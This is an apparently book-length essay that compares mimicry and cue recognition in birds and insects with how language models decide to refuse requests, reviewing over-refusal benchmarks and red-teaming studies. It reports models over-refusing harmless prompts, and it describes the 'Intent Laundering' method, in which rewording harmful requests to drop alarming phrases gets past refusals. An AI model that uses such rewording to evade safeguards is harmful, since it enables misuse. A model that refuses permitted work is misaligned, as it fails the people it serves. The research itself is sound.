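The swallows also seem to use spots only coarsely. *A machine learning approach to facilitate parasitic egg identification* found that one female's eggs resemble each other more than they resemble other females' eggs, which amounts to an egg signature. In earlier experiments, however, barn swallows failed to reject other swallows' eggs or good imitations, so they apparently don't use this signature to detect foreign eggs.

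### Chicks that beg for four

A cuckoo chick that has thrown everything else out of a reed warbler's nest gets about as much food as four warbler chicks would. In 1998, Davies, Kilner and Noble first tested whether size explained this by replacing a warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo. The parents brought it only about as much food as they would a single warbler chick, so size alone didn't explain the cuckoo's extra food.

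Sound was more important. A hungry cuckoo chick makes 5.6 calls a second, compared with 3.6 for a whole brood of warblers and about one for a blackbird chick. When the researchers played cuckoo calls next to a lone blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it at the rate they would feed a cuckoo. The calls of a warbler brood had the same effect. Playing the calls of a single warbler chick at ordinary nests did not increase feeding, so the parents weren't just responding to the loudspeaker.

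A year later, the same researchers revised the view that the cuckoo mimics a whole brood's display, concluding instead that it exploits the way its hosts already respond. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) found that warblers combine what they see with what they hear. A lone cuckoo can show only one open mouth, so it makes up for this by calling more. When a receiver adds cues together, an impostor can make up for a weak cue with a stronger one.

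A Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick gets rid of its nestmates, and a lone chick normally attracts less food. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, describe how the chick strengthens its visual signal by showing the arriving parents a wing patch the colour of its open mouth. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that chicks got less food when the researchers painted these yellow patches black. The patches don't look much like mouths to human eyes, but the nests are dark. The experiment changed a cue on a live chick, so its result doesn't depend on the hosts accepting an artificial bird.

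The cuckoo's call does not work on every host, and may even put some off. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls at barn swallow nests and expected the parents to bring more food. Males brought food less often than they did with no playback, and so did females when the calls came from cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers. Both sexes also fed less than they did when they heard swallow chicks. The comparison with swallow chicks is less reliable because those recordings were a few decibels louder, but that difference can't explain why parents fed less than they did with no playback.

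### Live ants among the dead

Harvester ants carry dead nestmates out to a refuse pile. To find out how the ants recognise a corpse, Wilson, Durlach and Roth soaked dead ants in acetone and daubed the extract onto small squares of filter paper (*Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, 1958). The first ants to find the squares took them straight to the refuse pile, but left untreated squares roughly where they were. Ants also threw away seeds treated with the extract, though they would normally have ignored or stored the seeds.

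On three occasions the researchers put the extract on live workers. Nestmates carried these workers to the refuse pile too, although the workers were moving normally. Each time the workers walked back to the nest, the others carried them out again, and this continued for an hour or two. Ants licked and chewed corpses whose chemicals had been removed with acetone, but when the researchers put extract back onto one of these corpses, the same ants took it to the refuse pile.

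Of the pure substances that Wilson and colleagues tested, only oleic acid, a fatty acid that builds up in dead insects, made the ants behave this way. They put the pure acid on paper and other small objects, but used only the whole extract on live ants. In *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, Gordon (1983) chilled 15 live workers and then put pure oleic acid on them. Their nestmates carried off only two, and had carried off none in nine earlier trials without chilling.

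Even with paper, the response depended on what the colony was doing. Ants took 45% of Gordon's treated papers to the refuse pile and 49% into the nest, apparently as food. They mostly took papers to the pile when many ants were clearing refuse or repairing the nest, and into the nest when many were feeding or gathering in groups. Wilson and colleagues might have studied a colony that was busy with cleaning and repairs.

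Other insects also seem to check more than one cue. In *Linoleic acid as corpse recognition signal in a social aphid*, soldiers pushed freshly killed aphids that smelled of a similar fatty acid, but seldom pushed live ones with the same smell, probably because the live ones moved. In Argentine ants, the chemicals that prompt nestmates to remove a corpse are present throughout life. *Use of an Argentine Ant, Linepithema humile, Semiochemical* reports that two other compounds mask these chemicals while the ant is alive and disappear soon after it dies.

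Oleic acid can therefore trigger removal, but it doesn't always. Words in requests to a language model may work the same way. "Poison" might cause a refusal in a standalone question but not halfway through a long discussion of a detective novel. Cue dependence measured in one context could therefore differ in another.

### Printed flies and wasps

Most of these experiments compare two or three versions of a cue, but finding out how close a mimic's likeness must be requires varying it in steps. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* by blending scans of real flies and wasps on a computer and printing the results in colour. The printed insects included blends that were 25%, 50% and 75% wasp, and some looked more like wasps than any natural hoverfly does.

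The researchers fixed the prints to the lids of small dishes and put them in a wood near Cambridge, where wild great tits could open them. Dishes with a fly on the lid held a mealworm, and those with a wasp were empty. At first the birds showed no preference, but after three weeks 88% of the first dishes they opened had flies on them. Then the researchers added the blends, all with mealworms underneath. After about ten more days, the birds opened the wasp dishes later than every other kind, including the 75% wasps.

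Taylor and colleagues also tested mantises and two kinds of spider, which had learned to associate the wasp print with a bad experience.

| Predator | Presentations | Least wasp-like print that got a wasp's full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Great tits | 3,071 | none of the blends |
| Jumping spiders | 57 | 75% wasp |
| Mantises | 40 | 50% wasp |
| Crab spiders | 50 | about 50% wasp |

The numbers for the mantises and spiders are small, and the birds had different training, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But protection from mantises rose sharply between 25% and 50% wasp, while protection from jumping spiders rose gradually. A test with only a pure fly and a pure wasp would have missed this difference.

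These blends changed every feature at once, so Taylor and colleagues made prints in which colour, size, pattern and shape varied independently. An insect could have a wasp's colours and a fly's body, for example. They trained 30 newly hatched domestic chicks to expect food with flies but not with wasps. The chicks attacked everything, but they hesitated for a median of 1.28 seconds over wasps and 0.86 seconds over flies. They hesitated longer over mixed insects whose colours were more wasp-like. Size had a smaller effect, although the fly and the wasp differed by only 2 millimetres in length. Pattern and shape mattered less.

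This ranking applies to one fly and one wasp. If the two had been almost the same colour, the chicks would presumably have relied more on size. Any ranking of cues for refusal also depends on how much each cue is changed, so a test that changes tone slightly and vocabulary drastically is not an equal comparison of the two.

The prints had opaque grey wings and no smell, and they didn't move. To check whether these differences mattered, Taylor and colleagues trained great tits on the prints and then replaced half of them with dead insects. The birds opened the printed flies first and the real flies next, and gave printed and real wasps the same low priority. The birds could tell at least some prints from real insects, but they applied what they had learned to both. Tests of refusal need a similar check, because the prompts that researchers write to isolate a cue may differ in many ways from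 the requests that people send.

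## How hosts defend themselves against mimics

Hosts can still defend themselves against a cuckoo that lays a good copy of their eggs. They can become more suspicious, lay eggs that are harder to copy, or check something the cuckoo has not copied yet. Some of these defences only trade one kind of error for the other, so that hosts accept fewer cuckoo eggs but reject more of their own. Others leave even an excellent mimic with little chance of being accepted.

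### Becoming more suspicious

Reed warblers are more likely to reject a lookalike egg after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, but this response can fade. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) combines nearly three decades of experiments on this response at Wicken Fen. The researchers put a stuffed or wooden cuckoo on the rim of some nests for five minutes, then added a painted resin egg resembling the warbler's own. At other nests, they added only the egg.

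In 1985 and 1986, the warblers rejected the lookalike egg at 9 of 23 nests (39%) where they had seen a cuckoo and at 1 of 25 (4%) where they had not. In 1999, Davies gave a higher rate for the stuffed cuckoo, 56%, but both rates are far above 4%. By 1997 the effect had gone. The warblers rejected the egg at 5 of 30 nests after seeing a cuckoo and at 6 of 39 without seeing one. In 2012 the figures were 1 of 14 and 3 of 26.

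Cuckoos had become rare by 2012, parasitising only 1% of nests, so a single glimpse of a grey, hawk-like bird was weak evidence of a cuckoo. In later experiments at the same site, when cuckoos were visiting about 5% of nests, seeing a model cuckoo twice at their own nest did not make the warblers reject more eggs. They rejected more only if they had seen one model at their own nest and another at a neighbour's, with alarm calls playing.

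The birds' rejection of eggs that looked *unlike* their own had fallen steeply by 1997, and in 2012 they still rejected such eggs at only 11 of 59 nests. They mobbed jays, which rob nests, about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive. Great reed warblers adjust in a similar way. According to *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, they reject moderately good copies more often after meeting an adult cuckoo or an obviously foreign egg.

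This defence is fast and reversible, which suits a threat that comes and goes. But it only moves the threshold for rejecting an egg, so the bird also throws out more of its own eggs.

### Egg signatures

In some host species, each female lays eggs of a single appearance throughout her life, but their colour and markings differ from those of other females' eggs. These distinctive appearances are called egg signatures. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed over a century ago that they make it harder for a parasite to fool many hosts. If all the females of a species laid identical eggs, a cuckoo lineage with one good copy could fool every one of them.

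A small example shows why. The rufescent prinia, an Asian songbird, lays eggs that are either white or blue and either plain or spotted, which makes four types. Liang, Yang and Takasu (2017), in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia*, modelled its contest with the plaintive cuckoo. In their calculations a prinia accepts a matching egg with probability 0.8, an egg that is wrong in one respect with probability 0.1, and an egg that is wrong in both with probability 0.01. If the four types are equally common and cuckoos choose nests at random, the average chance that a prinia accepts a cuckoo's egg is:

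(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 4 ≈ 0.25

If all prinias laid the same type of egg, a cuckoo that matched it would succeed 80% of the time. Evolving all four types wouldn't help the cuckoos if they still laid each egg in a random nest. They would also have to find the nests that match.

The defence also depends on whether the features vary independently. Suppose that white prinia eggs were always plain and blue ones always spotted. Half the eggs would still be white and half spotted, but there would be only two types, and a cuckoo that copied one of them would succeed (0.8 + 0.01) / 2 ≈ 41% of the time. If instead the eggs had three two-way features that all varied independently, and an egg wrong in all three had a 0.001 chance of success, the cuckoo's success rate would fall to about 14%.

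Signatures also have to change as the mimic adapts. Researchers have so far found only the two spotted types of egg among the cuckoos that lay in prinia nests, and Liang and colleagues use a model to show that this can't be stable. Prinias with plain eggs would have an advantage and spread, or, if a mutation gave some cuckoos plain eggs, those cuckoos would spread. Each type does best while its enemies are adapted to another. Depending on the mutation rate, the four types either settle at equal frequencies or keep rising and falling in turn.

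### Measuring how unpredictable eggs are

Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, tested whether real hosts combine features unpredictably. They measured eggs from 22 species of African warblers and weavers that a collector had gathered in southern Zambia, mostly within one district. Twelve of the species were hosts there, either of the cuckoo finch or of the diederik cuckoo. For each species the researchers took nine measurements of colour, brightness and pattern, as a bird would see them, and calculated the *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the eggs are. On the assumption that the traits follow bell curves, it is:

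entropy = constant + sum of ln(standard deviation of each trait) + ½ ln(determinant of the correlation matrix)

The middle term grows when individual traits vary more. The last term is zero when the traits are unrelated and negative when one helps predict another. For two traits with correlation r, it equals ½ ln(1 − r²), which is about −0.83 when r is 0.9.

Entropy was higher in the hosts than in the other species (p = 0.003). Both terms contributed, but only the difference in correlations appeared under every definition of a host that the researchers tried. Hosts therefore seem to have evolved mainly less predictable combinations of traits, and to a lesser extent wider variation in each trait. Some of the species that counted as non-hosts may have had parasites in the past, but this should have made the difference smaller. A comparison between species can't prove that parasites caused the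 difference. Village weavers provide better evidence of cause, because their eggs became less variable within 200 years in two populations that had escaped their parasites.

In theory, a signature works best if a female's own eggs look very similar, because a forgery then stands out. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, expected hosts to have both distinctive signatures and consistent clutches, but found that they tended to have one or the other. Among parasitised species, those with the most unpredictable combinations of egg traits had the least consistent clutches (p = 0.03). The other species showed no such relationship. The proposed explanation is that when most forgeries already fail because they match the wrong female, hosts may gain too little from more uniform eggs to evolve them.

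The evidence for this trade-off is fairly weak. The difference between hosts and non-hosts was only just significant (p = 0.05), and it was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for relatedness between species, counted birds with parasites elsewhere in Africa as hosts, or left out two outliers. Experiments do support the importance of combinations, though. Tawny-flanked prinias lay highly variable eggs, whereas all red-faced cisticolas lay turquoise eggs with blotches or fine dots. Both species combine their traits unpredictably and reject foreign eggs equally well.

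### A near-perfect mimic that mostly fails

African cuckoos lay in the nests of fork-tailed drongos, and their eggs look so much like the drongos' that researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo's egg until it hatched. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, tested whether signatures can protect a host even against mimicry this close. The average colours of the two species' eggs were too similar for a drongo to tell apart, according to a model of bird vision. A statistical classifier that used colour and pattern assigned 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs to the right species, whereas guessing would have got about half right.

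Then they ran 114 experiments at drongo nests in Zambia, replacing one egg with another drongo's egg as a stand-in for a cuckoo's. They picked similar-looking eggs where they could, because drongos would have rejected nearly all randomly chosen ones. The drongos still rejected 76 of the 114. The best predictor of their decisions was the overall distance between the two eggs across five measures of pattern, rather than any single feature. This fits a host that acts on whichever difference is large.

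Finally, the researchers simulated 1,000 random pairings of real cuckoo and drongo eggs and used the experiments to predict how often the drongo would reject the cuckoo's egg. The predicted rejection rate was 93.7%, compared with 35.9% if every cuckoo and drongo laid the average egg of its species. The drongo's advantage therefore comes largely from the variety of the eggs.

The 93.7% figure is a prediction, not an observed outcome for real cuckoo eggs. It is based on only 28 cuckoo eggs and a model that explained about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. The difference between the two predictions is more reliable than either number because both came from the same eggs and model.

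These results also show that a signature lets a drongo recognize her own eggs, which is much easier than telling drongo eggs from cuckoo eggs in general. An observer trying to tell the two species' eggs apart will do little better than chance because the cuckoo copies drongo eggs so well, but that general resemblance doesn't help the cuckoo much when a drongo is checking whether an egg is her own.

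A female African cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year would have about 1.26 accepted by drongos, and only about a fifth of drongo nests survive, so she would produce one fledgling every four years. Yet African cuckoos are still fairly common. Lund and colleagues suggest that they may live long enough to make up for breeding so rarely, or that cuckoos keep arriving from places where drongos defend themselves less well.

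### Checking the chick instead

A host that can't detect a mimic's egg can still reject the chick. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia rarely reject the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. But Langmore, Hunt and Kilner's *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* found that the birds abandoned 40% of the nests that held a lone chick of this species. They abandoned every nest that held a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses fairy-wrens only occasionally, but never abandoned their own broods.

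Both kinds of cuckoo chick were alone in the nest, but the fairy-wrens treated them differently, so they can't have been reacting only to the number of chicks. The regular parasite also did better than the occasional one, as one would expect if it had evolved to resemble fairy-wren chicks. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) concludes that this mimicry evolved in response to the rejection of chicks. According to ANU's *What's that in my nest*, copying the chicks of different hosts can split one cuckoo species into several.

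*Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim, 2011) describes video recordings of gerygones, another group of small Australian songbirds, picking up live cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throwing them out of the nest. Gerygones can do this soon after the cuckoo hatches, before it has destroyed the rest of the brood, and so save their own young. A fairy-wren that abandons its nest saves only the time and food it would have spent on the cuckoo. However, the samples were small, and in one of the two studies the gerygones made many mistakes.

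Sound may provide another cue. In 2012, Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported that female fairy-wrens call to their eggs and that their chicks' begging calls later contain elements of the mother's call. When the researchers swapped eggs between nests, the chicks sounded more like their foster mother than their genetic mother, so they had apparently learned part of the call before hatching. Adults responded less to recordings of cuckoos or other fairy-wrens' chicks than to recordings of their own chicks, so they seem to use the call to recognize their young.

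The evidence that chicks learn the call is stronger than the evidence that the call protects the nest. A cuckoo embryo hears the same calls, so the call only works as a password if cuckoos learn it badly or hatch too early to learn it. Weak responses to a recording also don't show that parents would abandon a nest, since they may also use the chick's appearance or the size of the brood to decide. Grim points out that researchers usually tested such cues one at a time, although a cue might matter only in combination with another. Whatever cues the fairy-wrens use, they stayed at 60% of the nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick.

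### Learning from the wrong brood

Hosts of the common cuckoo reject eggs that look slightly wrong, but they feed a cuckoo chick that grows to six times their own weight. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem offered an explanation, which Davies summarises. Hosts learn what their own eggs look like by seeing them in the nest. If a cuckoo parasitises a bird's first clutch, the bird learns to treat the cuckoo's egg as one of its own. From then on it mistakenly accepts cuckoo eggs, but it still recognises its own.

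The same mistake would be much worse with chicks. A bird that learned what its chicks look like from a parasitised first brood would see only the cuckoo, and would then reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

A simple calculation shows how strong the argument is. Let p be the chance that a cuckoo parasitises any given brood, n the number of broods after the first, B the value of a normal brood, and b what a bird gains by rejecting a cuckoo chick. Compared with a bird that accepts every chick, a bird that learns from its first brood can expect:

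loss from learning the wrong chick = p × n × (1 − p) × B

gain from rejecting later cuckoos = (1 − p) × n × p × b

Most of the terms cancel, and learning helps the host only if b is greater than B, however common cuckoos are. But rejecting the chick can't bring back the eggs it has destroyed. At best it lets the parents start a new nest, which is worth less than B on average because a cuckoo may find that one too. A bird that learns this way therefore does better to accept any chick in its nest.

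The argument assumes that hosts have to learn, and Grim doubts that most do. In many host species, birds breeding for the first time already reject foreign eggs, and researchers have typically found no effect of the female's age. If recognition is innate, a parasitised first brood can't corrupt it. The fairy-wrens and gerygones also show that rejecting chicks can evolve. But *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that inexperienced great reed warblers do accept foreign eggs and that older ones become more discriminating. The risk Lotem described is probably real in some species and absent in others. It applies to any receiver that learns from examples it can't check, and it is worst when the mimic has removed all the genuine examples.

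Grim favours a different explanation for why so few hosts reject chicks. A host that throws out most cuckoo eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick, so it faces little pressure to recognise one. Gerygones fit this explanation because they accept cuckoo eggs in nature, possibly because the eggs are dark and hard to see inside a domed nest.

### Why many hosts accept foreign eggs

Many host birds accept eggs that look nothing like their own. The dunnock, for example, lays plain turquoise eggs but accepts the common cuckoo's spotted brown one. Davies counted 15 species that accept such eggs among 58 cuckoo hosts, and 27 among 51 hosts of cowbirds, the brood parasites of the Americas.

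One explanation is *evolutionary lag*, meaning that rejecting the eggs would benefit the hosts, but they haven't had enough time to evolve the behavior. Brown-headed cowbirds spread through North America over the past two centuries as people cleared the forests, and met many new hosts. Species that have lived alongside them for longer reject more eggs. Among these old hosts, rejection is also more common where a cowbird chick does more damage, but new hosts don't show this pattern, as one would expect if only the old hosts had had time to adapt.

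Another explanation is that acceptance is an *equilibrium*. Rejection benefits hosts only above a critical rate of parasitism, as with the reed warblers. As rejection spreads, cuckoos decline, and parasitism may fall below that rate before every host rejects. The population can then settle into a mixture of accepters and rejecters. Hosts with small bills lose more by rejecting, because they can't remove a thick-shelled egg and would have to abandon the whole clutch.

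If the lag explanation is right, today's accepters should gradually become rejecters. If they are at an equilibrium, they should keep accepting unless parasitism increases. A rise in rejection wouldn't show which explanation is right, however, because individual birds can change their behaviour without any evolution, as the reed warblers did. Davies concludes that each explanation is probably true of some species.

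Parasites might also force hosts to accept their eggs. According to the *mafia hypothesis*, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1979, a parasite returns to the nest and destroys the brood if the host has removed its egg. Suppose a host raises two of its own young if it accepts the egg, and four if it rejects the egg and escapes punishment. Accepting is then better if the parasite punishes rejection more than half the time. A host of the common cuckoo raises none of its own young if it accepts, so no threat could make accepting worthwhile.

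The hypothesis can therefore apply only where some of the host's young survive beside the parasite. Davies cites experimental support from magpies, whose parasite is the great spotted cuckoo. But in 22 years of data on dark-eyed juncos, removing cowbird eggs did not lead to retaliation. Parasites may also destroy nests for another reason, sometimes called farming, which is to make the host start again at a time that suits the parasite. To distinguish the two, researchers must show that parasites destroy nests *because* their eggs are gone.

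### A mimic that wasn't one

Some apparent mimicry disappears when researchers measure it. Observers had long described the eggs of the Asian koel, a large cuckoo, as copies of the house crow's, because both are greenish with dark spots. *No evidence of host-specific egg mimicry in Asian koels* (Nahid, Fossøy and colleagues, 2021) compared koel eggs from the nests of house crows, common mynas and long-tailed shrikes on a university campus in Bangladesh.

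Koel eggs had similar patterns in all the hosts' nests, and those from myna and shrike nests were also similar in colour, but the hosts' own eggs differed widely. The largest koel eggs were in shrike nests, although shrikes lay the smallest eggs of the three hosts. A model of bird vision suggested that crows could easily tell koel eggs from their own in good light, though the researchers had no colour measurements of koel eggs from crow nests.

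This is probably because koels have little need of a disguise. In an earlier experiment, crows rejected only 2 of 22 model eggs and mynas none of 22. Too little time to evolve egg rejection is not an obvious explanation for the crows, since Sanskrit literature already mentioned them as hosts in the fourth century. Shrikes rejected 15 of 20 model eggs but regularly accept koel eggs, which are bigger than the models and may be too hard to remove. Accepting may also be the better choice, because shrikes can sometimes raise their own young beside a koel, and predators destroy about half of shrike nests anyway.

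### Which defences last

A defence that relies on a single, easily copied cue tends to lead to better mimicry. After hosts began rejecting odd-looking eggs, cuckoos evolved eggs that match the hosts' own. Fairy-wrens rejected odd-looking chicks, and their cuckoos evolved chicks that resemble fairy-wren chicks. Hosts can limit the damage for a while by becoming more suspicious, but this doesn't make it harder for cuckoos to evolve a closer match.

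Defences seem to last longer when the mimic has to give something up to copy the cue. The fairy-wrens' password is an example, if it works as proposed, because a cuckoo that stayed in the egg longer to learn the call would lose some of the head start it needs to throw out its rivals. Defences can also last when a cue has more versions than the mimic can copy. Each drongo signature may be easy enough to imitate, but a cuckoo's egg can match only a few, and the cuckoo doesn't know which nest it will need to match.

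## Tests that separate harmful wording from harmful requests

Researchers test whether a model reacts to wording or to harm by giving it harmless requests that contain alarming words and harmful requests that don't. A model that refuses the harmless requests and answers the harmful ones is probably reacting to the wording.

Researchers need to test both harmful and harmless requests, because a low refusal rate on harmless prompts could mean that a model distinguishes the two well or that it hardly refuses anything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, argues that refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly. It therefore adds 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

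### Alarming words in harmless requests

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. In early results, one version of Meta's Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon, while another responded that the question was "not meaningful".

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended this approach with a benchmark called XSB. It has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types, and each prompt comes with a note of the words that might cause a refusal. Some of the unsafe prompts are small edits of safe ones. For example, a question about strangling a tangled mess of Christmas lights becomes one about strangling a person.

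The researchers classified the answers of four open models by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, Llama-3.3 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1%, and Qwen2-VL, a small model that also handles images, 27.4%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that matches the model's figure for role-play prompts alone.) On the unsafe prompts, DeepSeek-R1 refused 81%, Llama-3.3 84% and Qwen2-VL 91%. Among these three, the models that refused fewer safe prompts also refused fewer unsafe ones, which suggests that they differ partly in how cautious they are.

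None of the models refuses every prompt that contains an alarming word. No model refused any of the 25 prompts asking for definitions or basic facts, such as the chemical composition of the nerve gas sarin. Yet Qwen2-VL refused 48% of harmless questions about historical events such as the Srebrenica massacre. The same kind of word seems to matter in one setting and not in another, as oleic acid did for Gordon's ants.

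Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the marked words cause refusals. They used a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a refusal, and in Llama-3.1-8B it identified the marked words with 82% accuracy. They then made four Llama models pay less attention to such words, and all four complied with more prompts, both safe and unsafe. In Llama-2-13B, compliance rose from 87% to 96% on safe prompts and from 28.5% to 44% on unsafe ones. This suggests that the same words contribute to both false and correct refusals. However, the marked word in an unsafe prompt is often what makes the request harmful, so a model that pays less attention to it may just understand the request less well.

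A multi-turn version, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, which might be a magical world or an ethics course, but many would be unsafe outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the first five prompts per scenario and 56% of all 20 prompts. Qwen2-VL's rate fell from just under 40% to 27%.

Those refusals are weaker evidence of a shallow cue than they appear, because from the second turn on, the models received only the current prompt and up to four preceding answers, without the scenario description. If a prompt is safe only because of its scenario, a model that no longer has that description may have good reason to refuse.

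### Are false refusals becoming rarer?

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026. The table shows how often they refused on three of these sets. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, and the other two columns cover harmless prompts. For Claude Opus 5, the figures in brackets show further prompts that a separate classifier stopped. The other models' filters stopped far fewer prompts overall.

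| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% (+1.2%) | 15.7% (+13.0%) | 59.7% (+34.6%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

Models now rarely refuse the safe prompts in XSTest. By comparison, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-chat complied with only 86% of them. But XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had years to train their models on similar prompts.

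*FalseReject* (2025) is a much harder set of 16,000 harmless queries that seem toxic, generated by language models across 44 categories. The paper tested 29 models and found that false refusals were common. Because the queries are meant to provoke false refusals, rates of 15% to 45% are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them. They do show that current models still refuse harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. False refusals have become rare for short questions with an obvious innocent meaning, but without results from the same prompts over several years, it is unclear whether they are also becoming rarer on harder prompts.

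Haiku 4.5 refused the most on both FalseReject and HarmBench, as one would expect of a very cautious model. HarmBench refusal rates don't directly measure safety, though, because a model can respond without refusing or complying, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out. It might answer a harmful request with harmless general advice, which OpenAI has trained its models to do since GPT-5.

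Jordan's data also show how easily refusals can be miscounted. Across all the prompts, the classifier stopped Opus 5 in 794 cases, while the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Someone who tested the product and counted every failure to answer would wrongly attribute the separate classifier's stops to the model's training. Another common shortcut, which itself relies on a shallow cue, is to count a refusal whenever an answer opens with a typical refusal phrase. This gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% when two other models judged the whole answer, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the same shortcut gave a rate that was too low, 7.0% instead of 11.5%.

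### Harmful requests without alarming words

False refusals mainly inconvenience people, but a model that misses harmful requests because they lack alarming words is a security problem, and the standard safety tests may be poor at detecting it. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited two of the most influential collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench. They found that a few alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", appear far more often than they would in requests from real adversaries, who have good reason to avoid them.

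Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are also nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter used software that scores how similar two texts are, up to a maximum of 1. Over 45% of the prompts were near-duplicates at a similarity of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies, so 520 refusals provide much less evidence than 520 independent tests would.

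Golchin and Wetter then removed the near-duplicates and tested ten models on what was left. Removing the alarming phrases raised the mean attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, from 3.86% to 87.54%. They conclude that the phrases, more than the malicious intent, caused the refusals.

The audit of the phrases and duplicates is convincing, but the experiment doesn't fully support this last conclusion. The rewritten requests differed from the originals in more than their alarming phrases, and no version kept those phrases while making all the other changes. Some of the phrases, such as "without getting caught", also aren't shallow cues, because they are part of what the user is asking for.

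The rewriting may also have removed evidence of harm. Golchin and Wetter wanted to imply the malicious intent instead of stating it. They knew what each request was for, but the rewritten text alone might reasonably suggest that most people who would write it meant no harm. In that case, a model's answer could still be dangerous, which should concern developers, but it wouldn't show that the model ignores evidence of harm in the text.

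The scoring has weaknesses too. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, and it used different rubrics for the two versions. An answer to an original request counted as a success if it was unsafe, but an answer to a rewritten request also had to be practical. For rewritten requests, the judge also had a description of the original malicious purpose. Three human experts checked 100 answers, and the judge agreed with their majority on safety in 90% of cases, more often than the experts agreed with one another. Errors of that size can't explain a gap of 84 percentage points. But the experts checked the answers, not the requests, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rewritten requests were as harmful as the originals.

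Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data for AI development and so has an interest in finding fault with free datasets. Their results are still worth taking seriously, but this interest is a reason to want an independent replication.

A fair comparison would use two versions of a request that match in what a full answer would enable someone to do, how much they reveal about their purpose, and their setting, length and level of detail. People who didn't know the hypothesis would confirm that the two versions were equally harmful, and a single rubric would apply to all the answers. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this by adding one unrelated word to harmful prompts. Their largest effect was 49 percentage points, well short of 84.

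Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found opposing evidence. Kwon sorted existing, unedited prompts into four groups of 120, by whether they were harmful and whether they contained words from a list of alarming terms. The list was fixed before the results came in. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, refused every harmful prompt, with or without the listed words. It also refused 59% of the harmless prompts that contained listed words and 8% of those that didn't.

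A refusal rate of 100% in both harmful groups could hide an effect of wording, because listed words can't raise a rate that is already at its maximum. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less readily. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with listed words and 59% of those without. With groups of this size, a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance, but an effect close to the size of the audit's would have been obvious.

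The two studies are broadly compatible. Kwon's harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, where requests tend to state their purpose bluntly even if they avoid the words on a particular list. A model could recognise openly stated harm in many wordings and still miss harm that a request only implies. Kwon also tested only vocabulary, in two tiny models, and other surface features, such as grammatical form, may matter more.

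### When the harm is not in the words

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal training is the wrong tool for agents. In a chat, harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to withhold it. An agent's action is harmful when it uses more authority than the user granted. For example, the word "delete" is harmless in most conversations, but if an agent has access to a company's user accounts, whether a deletion does harm depends on who asked for it and what they were entitled to ask for. Li and Zhao say that this information is missing from the text the model reads, so training can only teach the model which surface features tend to accompany attacks.

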